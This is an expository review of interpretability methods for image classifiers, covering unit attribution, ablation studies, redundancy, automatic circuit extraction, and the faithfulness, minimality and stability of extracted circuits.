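Suppose a downstream unit $D$ is active when either of two upstream units, $U$ and $V$, is active:

$$D = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - U - V)$$

A network can build this with an intermediate unit that inhibits $D$ and is active only when $U$ and $V$ are both missing. With $U = V = 1$, the intermediate unit has a pre-activation of −1 and an activation of 0, so $D$ is 1. Removing only $U$ raises the pre-activation to 0, but the activation stays at 0 and $D$ stays at 1. Removing only $V$ has the same effect. Removing both raises the intermediate unit's activation to 1, and $D$ falls to 0.

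The gradient is 0 because a small change in $U$ leaves the intermediate unit inactive. Relevance propagation with the basic rule also gives 0, because the inactive unit that connects $U$ and $V$ to $D$ adds nothing to $D$'s value, which comes entirely from its bias.

The Shapley value of $U$ averages its effect on $D$ over the two orders in which the units can be restored. Restoring $U$ first raises $D$ from 0 to 1, and restoring it second changes nothing, so its value is 0.5. Integrated gradients also give 0.5 when both activations rise together from zero, because $D$ rises with each of them at a rate of 1 until they reach 0.5, and then stops rising.

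The unit $D' = \max(0,\, U + V - 1)$, which needs both inputs, also equals 1 when $U = V = 1$.

| Measure | Credit to each unit when either one is enough | Credit to each unit when both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 1 |
| Relevance propagation, basic rule | 0 | 1 |
| Zero ablation of one unit | 0 | 1 |
| Mean ablation of one unit, if both averages are 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
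| Integrated gradients from zero, both rising together | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Zero ablation correctly predicts the effect of deleting $U$. It is misleading only if taken to show that $D$ has nothing to do with $U$. The Shapley value does not have this problem, but it gives the two opposite arrangements the same score of 0.5, and no deletion in either case changes the output by that amount. Understanding how the units work together requires looking at the separate removals that the Shapley value averages.

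Conductance can also depend on the order in which units activate during the fade from black. If $U$ reaches its full activation before $V$ becomes active, conductance attributes $D$ entirely to $U$, although $U$ and $V$ are interchangeable in the final image.

### Removing units from trained classifiers

A unit's activation is a poor predictor of how much it contributes. Dhamdhere and colleagues compared several measures on InceptionV1, using 100 photographs. For each photograph, they took the ten units that each measure ranked highest, removed them one at a time, and recorded the drop in the top category's score. The drops correlated at 0.07 with activation, 0.79 with conductance and 0.92 with gradient times activation. They warn that this test favors gradient times activation, because removing one unit at a time is much like computing a gradient. Looking only at each measure's top ten probably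 also weakens the correlations, but 0.07 is still very low.

They also removed units in order of conductance until the network changed its answer, which took 3.7 units on average and never more than 16. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, computed integrated gradients for hidden units of ResNet-50 over 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The contributions were concentrated at fewer positions than the activations were, so units are often active at positions where their activity hardly affects the answer.

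Correlation with the output is also an unreliable measure of a unit's influence, because a unit with no effect on the output can follow it closely if both depend on the same earlier units. Lengerich, Konam and colleagues (2017) used this measure in *Towards Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks via Input Resampling*. They made 50 noisy copies of an image, ranked units by how closely their activations followed the network's output, and took a high rank to mean a large influence.

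The best-known ablation study asks whether units that respond mainly to one category are the important ones. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's class selectivity as

$$s = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the category that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 on dogs and 2 on everything else scores 0.5. They then set units to zero and measured how much the network's error on test images rose.

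Selectivity and importance had a correlation of 0.095 in a small network for handwritten digits. The correlation was −0.428 in an 11-layer network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and came almost entirely from the early layers. Removing selective units from a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet did no more damage than removing others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that finding the best stimulus for single units "may be misleading" as a way to understand a network.

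This conclusion is too strong for curve detectors, because the study measured selectivity for categories, not features. A unit whose activation averages 20 on its best category and 18 on the rest has a selectivity of only 0.05, however precisely it detects curves. Morcos and colleagues say that their result might not apply to selectivity for features.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, repeated the experiment but measured the loss of accuracy for each category separately. They removed units from AlexNet and ResNet-18, trained either on ImageNet or on photographs of 365 kinds of scene. Removing a single unit almost always lowered overall accuracy by less than one percentage point. But for more than half of the units in the last convolutional layer of the AlexNet trained on scenes, removing the unit lowered accuracy on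 at least one category by over 10 points. Removing a unit that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points.

The two results are compatible because an average over hundreds of categories hides large losses in a few of them. Removing a unit for beds lowered accuracy by 23 points on "youth hostel" and 15 on "bedroom", but by only about 0.1 points on average over all 365 categories. Zhou and colleagues also confirmed that selective units matter no more than others for overall accuracy, although they matter more for the category most affected by their removal.

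Judging a unit by whichever of 365 categories loses the most accuracy when it is removed will make any unit look somewhat important. Each category had only 200 test images, so some accuracies fall by chance. Zhou and colleagues controlled for this well by also removing random directions from the same layer, which lowered accuracy in the worst-affected categories less than removing single units did.

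They also tested whether knowing what activates a unit is enough to predict which category's accuracy will fall most when the unit is removed. They fitted a simple program to three trained copies of AlexNet and tested it on two others. It was right for about 39% of units, whereas random guessing among 365 categories would rarely be right. What activates a unit therefore helps predict what it contributes, but even this rough prediction was wrong for most units.

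Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, removed units from the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 scene categories. For each category, they ranked the layer's 512 units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on training images, then measured how much removing groups of units reduced accuracy on new images. Accuracy on a category means telling it apart from all the others, so guessing scores 50%. The four most important units for "ski resort" respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

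Ghorbani and Zou ranked all 17,216 units before the output of Inception-v3, a later relative of InceptionV1, by their Shapley values for overall accuracy. To remove a unit, they replaced its activation with its average.

| Study | What the experimenters removed | Accuracy over all categories | Accuracy on one category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | One unit for beds | 50.6% → 50.4% | Youth hostel: down 23 points |
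| Bau and colleagues | The 4 most important units for "ski resort" | Not given | Ski resort: 81.4% → 64.0% |
| Bau and colleagues | The 20 most important for "ski resort" | 53.3% → 52.6% | Ski resort: 81.4% → 53.5% |
| Bau and colleagues | The other 492 | 53.3% → 2.1% | Ski resort: 81.4% → 77.7% |
| Ghorbani and Zou | The 10 with the highest Shapley values | 74% → 38% | Not given |
| Ghorbani and Zou | The 20 with the highest Shapley values | 74% → 8% | Not given |
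| Ghorbani and Zou | 20 random units | No change | Not given |

"Ski resort" is typical of the 365 categories. On average, removing the 20 most important units left accuracy at 53.0%, while removing the other 492 instead lowered accuracy by only 3.6 points.

Removing 20 top units left overall accuracy almost intact in Bau and colleagues' study but nearly destroyed it in Ghorbani and Zou's. The two studies selected different kinds of units. Bau and colleagues looked only in a late layer, for units that matter to one category. Ghorbani and Zou looked for units that matter across categories and found most of them in early layers, where they respond to properties that many later units depend on, such as vertical stripes or the difference between black and white. Morcos and colleagues also found that removing early units does more harm. When Ghorbani and Zou instead searched for units important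 to one category, such as "zebra", they found them more often in deep layers, and removing 40 of them left overall performance intact.

The experiment establishes that the last layer's evidence for one category passes through a small number of units, many of which respond to something a person would expect. These units are not sufficient on their own, since the 20 units for ski resorts, for example, still receive their input from every earlier layer. The units that Bau and colleagues could match most closely to a visual concept were also important to more categories.

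A single score per unit can't show this kind of specialization. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) extends Shapley values to networks with many outputs, so each unit gets one value per output. A unit that responds to beds would have a large value for "youth hostel" and values near zero for most other scenes, instead of one small average.

### Redundancy

Several units in a convolutional network often respond to similar things. The ten curve detectors of mixed3b have overlapping preferences, so if unit 379 were removed, the others would still respond to many of the same curves. If a later unit receives input from the whole family, the effect of removing one detector may understate how much the family matters.

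*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) names redundancy of this kind as a reason why ablations of single units have given conflicting results. One remedy is to remove units in pairs and check whether the damage adds up:

$$I(U,V) = \Delta_{UV} - \Delta_U - \Delta_V$$

This is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when either unit is enough and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when both are necessary, so its sign distinguishes two arrangements that have the same Shapley values. But a layer of 512 units has 130,816 pairs, and testing them all would still miss a group of three units in which any one is enough.

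Zhou and colleagues studied groups of units by greedy ablation, removing at each step the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a category. Removing five units lowered accuracy on the category by 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random sets of the same size had almost no effect. A greedy search can still miss two units that can fully replace each other, because at the first step removing either one alone does not reduce accuracy.

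*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) suggests addressing this in language models by removing one set of components, then looking for others whose removal has become more harmful. In the example above, removing $U$ raises $V$'s effect from 0 to 1.

The amount of redundancy depends on training. Morcos and colleagues trained some networks on randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, and found that these lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels as units were removed. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 photographs, the five that did best on new images also withstood removals better than the five that did worst. Networks that perform well seem to rely less on any single unit, which would make them harder to explain one unit at a time.

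Dropout is a training method that switches off random units at each step so that the network can't depend on any one of them. When Zhou and colleagues applied it to the last convolutional layer, the largest loss from removing a single unit fell sharply, and fewer units matched a recognizable concept. Removing units from the preceding layer caused larger losses than before.

Researchers who study language models often describe redundancy as self-repair, since later components partly restore the output after an earlier one is removed. Despite the name, nothing in the example with $U$ and $V$ adjusts to the damage. The weights are the same before and after the removal, and $V$ was already enough to keep $D$ active. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues similarly that compensation in language models is a property the network already has, which ablation only exposes.

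Ablating a unit also doesn't show what would have happened if the network had never learned it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment by Leavitt and Morcos, who penalized class selectivity during training. They found that networks don't need to learn class selectivity, and that learning it sometimes impairs them. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), however, found that selectivity matters in the first rounds of training. A trained network may therefore keep units that were useful for learning but now contribute little.

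### Inhibition

An inhibitory unit contributes by lowering the activation of a later unit, so removing it can raise that activation. Whether an experiment detects this depends on the images it uses. In the earlier example of a curve unit, the input for opposing curves prevented a false response to dense texture but was inactive on a clean matching curve, so an experimenter who tested only photographs of such curves would wrongly conclude that this input does nothing.

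The sign of a unit's outgoing weight doesn't determine the sign of its contribution to units further along. In the either-one example, $U$ and $V$ inhibit a unit that inhibits $D$, so they raise $D$ through two negative weights. Gradients reflect these signs as long as the units along the path are active, but activations don't, because they are never negative after a ReLU.

Many units also affect a later unit by several routes. Suppose a unit raises $D$ by 1 through one intermediate unit and lowers it by 0.6 through another. Removing the unit lowers $D$ by 0.4, which is its total effect. If we remove it but hold the second intermediate unit at its original activation, $D$ falls by 1. The total effect is enough to predict the result of deleting the unit, but explaining how the network works also requires knowing about the two routes, since a single weak connection could also produce a total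 of 0.4.

Suppression is easy to see in some image generators. Bau and colleagues studied a generative adversarial network that turns random numbers into pictures of churches. When they removed the 20 units that best matched trees, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%, and the pictures showed walls and windows where the trees had been. The network had apparently computed these details and then drawn trees over them.

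In the same network they also forced units on. Setting 20 units for doors to high activations added a door to a building, especially where there was already a window, but almost never added one in the sky or on a tree. The effect of the same change thus ranged from large to none depending on where it was made, and a single number for a unit's contribution is an average over such contexts.

Whether a unit inhibits later units is a separate question from whether it harms the network's accuracy. Ghorbani and Zou studied a network that classifies faces as male or female and makes many more mistakes on black women than on other groups. They ranked its units by their Shapley values for accuracy on a balanced set of faces and removed those with the most negative values. Accuracy on black women's faces rose from 54.7% to 81.9%. A negative value means that the unit makes the network less accurate,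 which an excitatory unit can do by raising the wrong score. An inhibitory unit can be essential for accuracy because it rules out a wrong answer.

### What to put in the unit's place

Removing a unit can hurt a network's performance merely because later layers then receive inputs unlike any they received in training. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value for a component that is always active. If a unit varies between 9 and 11 on ordinary images, setting it to 0 mostly measures how later layers respond to a value that those images never produce. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that setting registers to zero exaggerates how much the network depends on their content. Registers are extra slots in a vision transformer that correspond to no part of the image.

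Ghorbani and Zou replaced a unit's output with its average rather than zero, to preserve the typical strength of the signal. But Morcos and colleagues compared the two methods in their CIFAR-10 networks and found that using the average did significantly more damage than using zero.

They don't explain this, but the reason may be that unit 379 is usually inactive. Its average activation is a small positive number, so mean ablation gives later units a weak curve signal at every position in every image. That never happens in ordinary use, when later units usually receive zero from it. If this is right, zero is the better replacement for units that are usually inactive, and the average is better for units that are always active. Comparisons between studies should account for which replacement each one used.

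Two other replacements are used, mostly for language models. Resample ablation uses the unit's activation on a different input, which is a value that really occurs but may not fit with the other activations. Optimal ablation uses the constant that harms performance least. Shapley values have the same problem, since they average over networks with many units removed at once. Ghorbani and Zou save computing time by assuming that the network no longer works once too many units are removed, and counting the effect of further removals as zero.

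The effect of an ablation also depends on its size, because any large enough change to a layer will lower accuracy, whether or not it removes something the network uses. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) tests for this in a recent vision network by comparing each ablation with artificial disturbances of the same size at the same positions. One version keeps the magnitude of every change but flips signs, which breaks the connection to what the removed part had computed. In these experiments, which removed whole blocks of layers, the way the rest of the network compensated depended on what a block computes and not on the size of the disturbance. The same control would work for single units, but the large ablation studies of 2018 and 2020 did not include it. Zhou and colleagues came closest by removing random directions, but they did not match each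 one to the size of a particular unit's activation.

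## Tracing circuits across several layers

To explain how InceptionV1 recognizes a dog's head, researchers have to trace the connections through several layers, from units that respond to fur, eyes and snouts to units that respond to whole heads. They then have to check that these connections account for the final response. The Circuits team first traced them by hand, and later researchers wrote programs to search for them.

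### The dog-head circuit

An ImageNet classifier has to tell about a hundred breeds of dog apart, and InceptionV1 has many units for parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit for dog heads through four of its layers. Over three layers, the network keeps two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. Both pathways then excite the same units, which therefore respond to a dog's head facing either way.

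The team calls this pattern "unioning over cases": the network detects each case separately and then joins them. A small formula shows what the inhibition adds. Let $l$ and $r$ be the evidence at one position for a head facing left and a head facing right, and let $k$ be the strength of the inhibition:

$$L = \max(0,\, l - k r), \qquad R = \max(0,\, r - k l), \qquad H = L + R$$

| Evidence at one position | $H$ with $k = 0$ | $H$ with $k = 0.5$ | $H$ with $k = 1$ |
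|---|---|---|---|
| Left only ($l = 1$, $r = 0$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right only ($l = 0$, $r = 1$) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both ($l = 1$, $r = 1$) | 2 | 1 | 0 |

With $k = 0.5$, $H$ behaves like a logical OR. With $k = 1$, it behaves like an exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of its inputs is true. Olah and colleagues say the real circuit has "some XOR like properties". The inhibition suppresses evidence for both directions when it appears in the same place, as in a jumble of eyes, fur and snout. Two dogs facing opposite ways in different parts of a photograph are still detected, because the network repeats the calculation at every position.

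The network could have detected heads more crudely by adding up those parts wherever they appear, and the team was somewhat surprised that training produced the more careful method. The weights also encode where the parts belong. Some units respond to a head with a neck, and the head excites them only when it is on the correct side. In the joining step, the excitatory weights for the two directions extend from the centre towards different sides, so the snouts meet at the same point.

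As with the boundary detector, the two routes cancel when $k = 1$. The expanded weight from $l$ to $H$ is then $1 - k = 0$, so anyone who skipped the middle layer would miss the circuit.

The evidence for this circuit is weaker than for the curve circuit. Olah and colleagues inferred it from the weights and left testing it by editing those weights to a later article. They also mention that parts of a head can affect the final units more directly, without going through either pathway, but they don't say how much of the response depends on these direct routes. The mirrored pathways could therefore be the main mechanism or a refinement of a cruder one. To find out, someone would have to remove everything except these pathways and measure how much of the response remains.

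### Extracting a circuit automatically

Programs that extract circuits make this measurement part of the search. Most follow roughly the same procedure:

1. Choose a target, such as a unit or an output category, and a set of images that activate it.
2. Score every upstream unit or connection by its estimated contribution to the target on those images.
3. Remove the lowest-scored ones, usually by setting them to zero.
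4. Check whether the target still responds as before, and continue until it no longer does.
5. Test the last circuit that passed on new images.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2022) used this kind of pruning to preserve the response to a single feature. Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extended the method to all 1,000 output categories of AlexNet. They score each connection by gradient times activation, averaged over images. Four images per category were enough for a stable ranking. They prune the fully connected layers near the output first, then the convolutional layers. As they go, they adjust the target's bias because removing connections shifts the target's overall activation.

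To test a circuit, they run the full network but replace the target's activation with the one that the circuit produces. The other 999 outputs stay as they were. The measure, circuit substitution accuracy (CSA), is

$$\text{CSA}_c = \frac{\text{images of } c \text{ labelled } c}{\text{all images of } c} - \frac{\text{other images labelled } c}{\text{all other images}}$$

On 30 new images per category, the circuits averaged 47.5%, compared with 52.3% for the unpruned network. The average "sparsity" was 45.3%. The paper doesn't define the term, which usually means the share of connections removed, but about half remained whether it means the share removed or the share kept.

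*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025), a conference abstract from the same laboratory, reports much smaller circuits for AlexNet. These needed a median of 5.0% of connections to reach 85% of the unpruned CSA. The longer paper's circuits kept slightly more of the CSA, 90.9%, but were roughly ten times as large. Medians and averages are not directly comparable, and the procedures may have differed in other ways. But circuit size evidently depends on the extraction method as well as on the network.

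Pruning also often improved the CSA, which peaked at 188% of its unpruned value with a median of 13.3% of connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between pathways, and that pruning removes some of this inhibition. This fits the scoring method as they describe it, because connections that lower the target's activation get negative scores and are among the first removed.

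The measure may explain part of the improvement, because it hardly penalizes false alarms. With 30 images in each of 1,000 categories, there are 29,970 images outside the target category. If the full network recognizes 15 of the target's 30 images and raises no false alarms, its CSA is 50%. A circuit that recognizes 27 but also wrongly accepts 300 of the others scores 90% − 1% = 89%, although 300 of its 327 positive answers are wrong. Choosing the bias that maximizes CSA, as in the longer paper, encourages this trade-off. Whatever the cause, a circuit that scores 188% of the original has not preserved the original unit's behaviour.

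### Circuits for concepts within an image

A category is coarse, since a photograph of a scoreboard may also contain flags, a clock and the sky. Other methods look for circuits for individual concepts like these. *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) starts from a few example images and scores connections between layers by activation times gradient, which yields one circuit for what the examples have in common. The *Visual Concept Connectome* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) represents concepts as directions, breaks the concepts for one class into finer ones in earlier layers, and measures how strongly they are connected. Using directions makes it harder to tell which units represent a concept.

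Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, work forwards through the network instead of backwards from an output. For a given photograph, they start from each unit whose activation is in the top 1% of its values across the dataset. They connect unit $i$ to unit $j$ in the next layer if two scores are high enough:

$$S_{\text{sens}} \propto \max\big(0,\; a_j - a_j^{(-i)}\big), \qquad S_{\text{flow}} = \frac{|T_i \cap T_j|}{|T_i|}$$

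Here $a_j^{(-i)}$ is $j$'s activation when $i$ is set to zero, and $T_i$ and $T_j$ are the sets of images that activate $i$ and $j$ most. If each set has ten images and four are in both, the second score is 0.4. The program then repeats the step from every unit it has added. For the scoreboard photograph, it found 17 circuits, including one each for the sky, the flags and the clock.

Both scores favour connections that people can easily understand. The first discards inhibition, so the dog-head circuit would look like a plain OR, without the competition between its pathways. The second discards strong connections between units with different top images, because these are hard to interpret. But a detector for a whole may depend on a detector for one of its parts even when their top images are quite different.

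To test the circuits, Kwon and colleagues removed all the units in them and compared the drop in the output score (the value before conversion to a probability) with the drop from removing the same number of other units. They averaged the results over 100 photographs.

| Units removed | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 | MobileNetV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 | 17.34 |
| Random units | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 | 15.01 |
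| Units in the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 | 12.95 |
| As many units outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 | 15.88 |

The circuits clearly contain units that matter for these photographs. But the search starts from units that are unusually active on the photograph, and many of the other units are probably inactive, so a fairer comparison would remove equally active units outside the circuits. The experiment also doesn't show whether the circuits could produce the answer without the rest of the network.

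In a study with 33 people, more than 90% found the connections appropriate, and 70% judged that the method captured more meaningful and diverse concepts than the Visual Concept Connectome. Kwon and colleagues also used the circuits to investigate why ResNet-50 had classified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Switching off a circuit whose images resembled soccer balls raised the score for "schipperke", as did doubling the activations in a circuit for features of the dog.

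Other methods discard more of the information in the weights. *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025) first finds a small part of an image that preserves the network's decision. For one photograph of a dog, about 5% of the pixels were enough, and the network's confidence rose from 0.26 to 0.53. The method then draws a circuit from the most active units in each layer, scoring each connection by the size of its weights times the upstream unit's activity. Since the score ignores the signs of the weights, the circuit doesn't show whether one unit excites or inhibits another.

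### Faithfulness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is switched off or held at fixed values. The result depends on the images tested and the values given to the removed parts. Most studies test a sample of images and one kind of replacement, so the circuit could fail to match the full network on a slightly different image.

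Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove faithfulness over whole regions of images. Let $f_G(z)$ be the full network's output for image $z$, and $f_C(z \mid \alpha)$ the circuit's output when the removed parts have the fixed values $\alpha$. A circuit is input-robust if

$$\lVert f_C(z \mid \alpha) - f_G(z) \rVert \le \delta$$

for every possible image $z$ within a small distance of the chosen photographs, where $\delta$ is the tolerated difference. It is patching-robust if the difference stays within $\delta$ on the chosen photographs for every $\alpha$ that the network can produce on some image in a given region.

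Because the region contains infinitely many images, Hadad and colleagues can't test them all. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network and use a verifier, a program that calculates bounds on the outputs as the input varies over the region. If the two outputs must stay close enough under these bounds, the guarantee holds for every image in the region.

Most ordinary circuits failed this test. For a network that classifies handwritten digits, a greedy search that checked only sampled images found circuits of 12.6 units on average, and 19.2% of them were input-robust. Searches that used the verifier found circuits averaging 15.8 units, all of them robust. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, 46.5% of the ordinary circuits passed. The guarantee requires only a few extra units but much more computing time. Each digit circuit took about ten minutes instead of 0.3 seconds, and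 CIFAR-10 circuits took about 50 minutes. Current verifiers can't handle the largest networks, and the proof doesn't cover images outside the small regions.

Minimality requires that a circuit contain nothing unnecessary. Hadad and colleagues explain the difficulty with a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1. Its six nodes compute

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

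where $\oplus$ is XOR. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes. The pairs $v_2, v_3$ and $v_4, v_5$ cancel, so the output is always $x_2$. There are four grades of minimality:

| Grade | Requirement | Faithful circuit that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node breaks the circuit | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single node breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
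| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of nodes breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer nodes | $v_1$ |

Starting from the full network and removing one node at a time, we can remove only $v_6$. Removing any other node changes the output for some input, so the search stops with five nodes even though one would be enough.

The last two circuits in the table have no node in common, yet both are right for every input:

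| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Full network | Circuit $v_1$ | Circuit $v_2 \oplus v_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ⊕ 0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 ⊕ 1 = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 ⊕ 0 = 1 |

Someone who found the first circuit would say that the network copies $x_2$, while someone who found the second would say that it reads $x_1$ and reverses it if the inputs differ. Testing more images couldn't distinguish the circuits, because they give the same output for all four possible inputs.

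A greedy search finds a subset-minimal circuit if adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. The toy network violates this condition because $v_1$ is faithful alone but not together with $v_2$. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under two assumptions, the condition holds if a circuit has to be both input-robust and patching-robust. First, the region for the replacement values must contain the region for the images. Second, any combination of activations taken from different images in that larger region must occur on a single image there. Real networks seem unlikely to meet the second assumption exactly, because their earlier activations determine their later ones.

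Even the strictest grade doesn't guarantee a unique circuit. In the earlier example, where either $U$ or $V$ is enough to activate $D$, $U$ alone and $V$ alone are both circuits of the smallest possible size.

### Stability

A circuit is stable if researchers find the same one when they use different images of the same thing. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) add a guarantee of stability to any method for extracting circuits. They delete each image with 60% probability, run the method on the rest, and repeat this 1,000 times. They keep only the units that appear in more than 95% of the resulting circuits.

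The guarantee covers a number of edits to the image set, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one image. For a deletion probability $p$ and a threshold $\tau$, that number is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

If someone replaces one image, the 60% of runs that delete it are unaffected. At worst, a unit found in 95% of runs disappears from the other 40%, so its share falls to 55%, which is still a majority. The formula therefore gives $r = 1$ for $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$. The same threshold would cover five edits only if each run deleted about 89% of the images, leaving few from which to extract a circuit. Because the shares are estimated from a limited number of runs, the guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

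Testing for stability helps find accidental features. In the circuit for "digital watch", the units that passed responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those left out responded to hands and wrists. But if every photograph in the set had shown a wrist, a wrist unit could have passed. The guarantee concerns the extraction method's choices, and doesn't show that a unit belongs to the concept or that the circuit is faithful. The stability test can also exclude something necessary. If a method keeps either $U$ or $V$ at random, each appears in about half of the runs, so neither passes even though the circuit needs one of them.

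Anani and colleagues also report that stable circuits are smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. In ResNet-101, the stable circuits kept about 34% of the units and reached 95% accuracy. Ordinary circuits kept 70% of the units and reached 83% accuracy, while the full network reached 78%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that are hard for classifiers, the full network scored 7% and the stable circuits scored 94%.

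However, each circuit's accuracy is measured only on images of its own category, so a network that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Anani and colleagues explain that larger circuits include features that compete with the category. Removing those features would raise the score even if the circuit were no better at recognizing crocodiles. Comparing two circuits of the same kind is informative about which units help, but an accuracy far above the full network's is evidence against a circuit's faithfulness.

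### Circuits in vision transformers

In a vision transformer, each image patch has a list of numbers called the residual stream. Attention heads, which move information between patches, and MLP blocks, which process each patch separately, add to this stream. Each head or block takes as input the sum of everything added before it, so it can receive input directly from any earlier layer, unlike a unit in InceptionV1.

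Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use these components as nodes and their contributions to one another as connections. To keep the search manageable, they treat all the heads in a layer as a single receiver, though each head still counts as a separate sender. Their method, Vi-CD, compares two versions of each photograph, the original $x$ and a copy $\tilde{x}$ in which software has cut out the object and filled in the background. The input to component $v$ is

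$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \Big( i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde{x}) \Big)$$

where $r_u$ is the contribution of an earlier component $u$, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the connection belongs to the circuit and 0 if not. Suppose three components contribute 4, 1 and 2 for a photograph of a zebra, and 1, 1 and 2 for the copy without it. Only the first connection has to be in the circuit, because the others pass on the same values either way.

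The program tries removing each connection in turn and leaves it out if the target's score hardly changes. In ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections recognized their categories almost perfectly. The best earlier method that the researchers adapted from language models needed about ten times as many connections for similar accuracy. The removed connections still supply what they would for an image without the object, and the circuit adds what the object changes. The results therefore aren't comparable with those for AlexNet circuits, where the removed weights are set to zero.

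The nodes are also much larger than convolutional units. A single MLP block contains thousands of units, and an attention head adds a vector of hundreds of numbers to each patch's representation. Vi-CD shows which components pass on information about a zebra, but not whether that information concerns its stripes, its legs or the shape of its head. Żukowska and colleagues suggest combining their method with an analysis of the units inside each component.

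They also found that circuits extracted from different samples of the same category overlap only partly. The overlap, measured as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number found in either, was between 0.6 and 0.8, so two circuits of 100 connections each would share 75 to 89. Circuits for two breeds of corgi had more in common with each other than with the circuit for a revolver.

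Żukowska and colleagues see the differences as real redundancy and propose that extraction should yield a range of plausible circuits instead of one correct answer. Some of the differences could also be due to chance, because a connection close to the cut-off may pass with one sample and fail with another. Testing the shared connections alone would help to separate the two explanations. The other connections are mostly noise if the shared ones are faithful by themselves; otherwise, the network has several ways to complete the circuit.

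### Whether people can understand an extracted circuit

AlexNet has about 60 million weights, so even a circuit with 5% of its connections has around three million. The curve circuit has only 50,000 and can be described briefly because it is symmetric. Pruning returns a list of connections without looking for symmetry, and someone still has to find out what each unit responds to and why the connections have the weights they do.

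A circuit can be useful before anyone has described what its components compute. Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for typographic attacks, in which a word written on an image changes the answer of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text. They averaged the difference in activations between images with and without the added text, then reduced this difference in the circuit's components. For large text, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. When the text ran around the border, attacks fell by a similar amount, but clean accuracy dropped from 57.1% to 49.9%. Intervening on equally large sets of connections outside the circuits did not have the same effect, so the circuits did contain components that matter for the attack.

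People can follow the dog-head circuit, but nobody has reported how much of the final units' response it explains. Researchers could test the circuit's description by setting the inhibitory weights between the two pathways to zero. If the description is right, the final units should respond about as before to a clear head facing either way, and more strongly to images that combine parts of heads facing both ways at the same position.

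## Units that respond to several unrelated things

Tracing a circuit requires a description of every unit in it, but for some units no single description works. Unit 55 of mixed4e, one of InceptionV1's later layers, responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. Olah and colleagues reject the explanation that these share some subtle property, because feature visualization shows a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate things.

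A unit that responds to several unrelated things is polysemantic. A unit can respond to images that look different without being polysemantic, as long as one description covers them all. For example, the last units in the dog-head circuit respond to heads facing left and heads facing right, but "dog's head" describes both. Unit 55 is polysemantic because the things it responds to can only be described by listing them.

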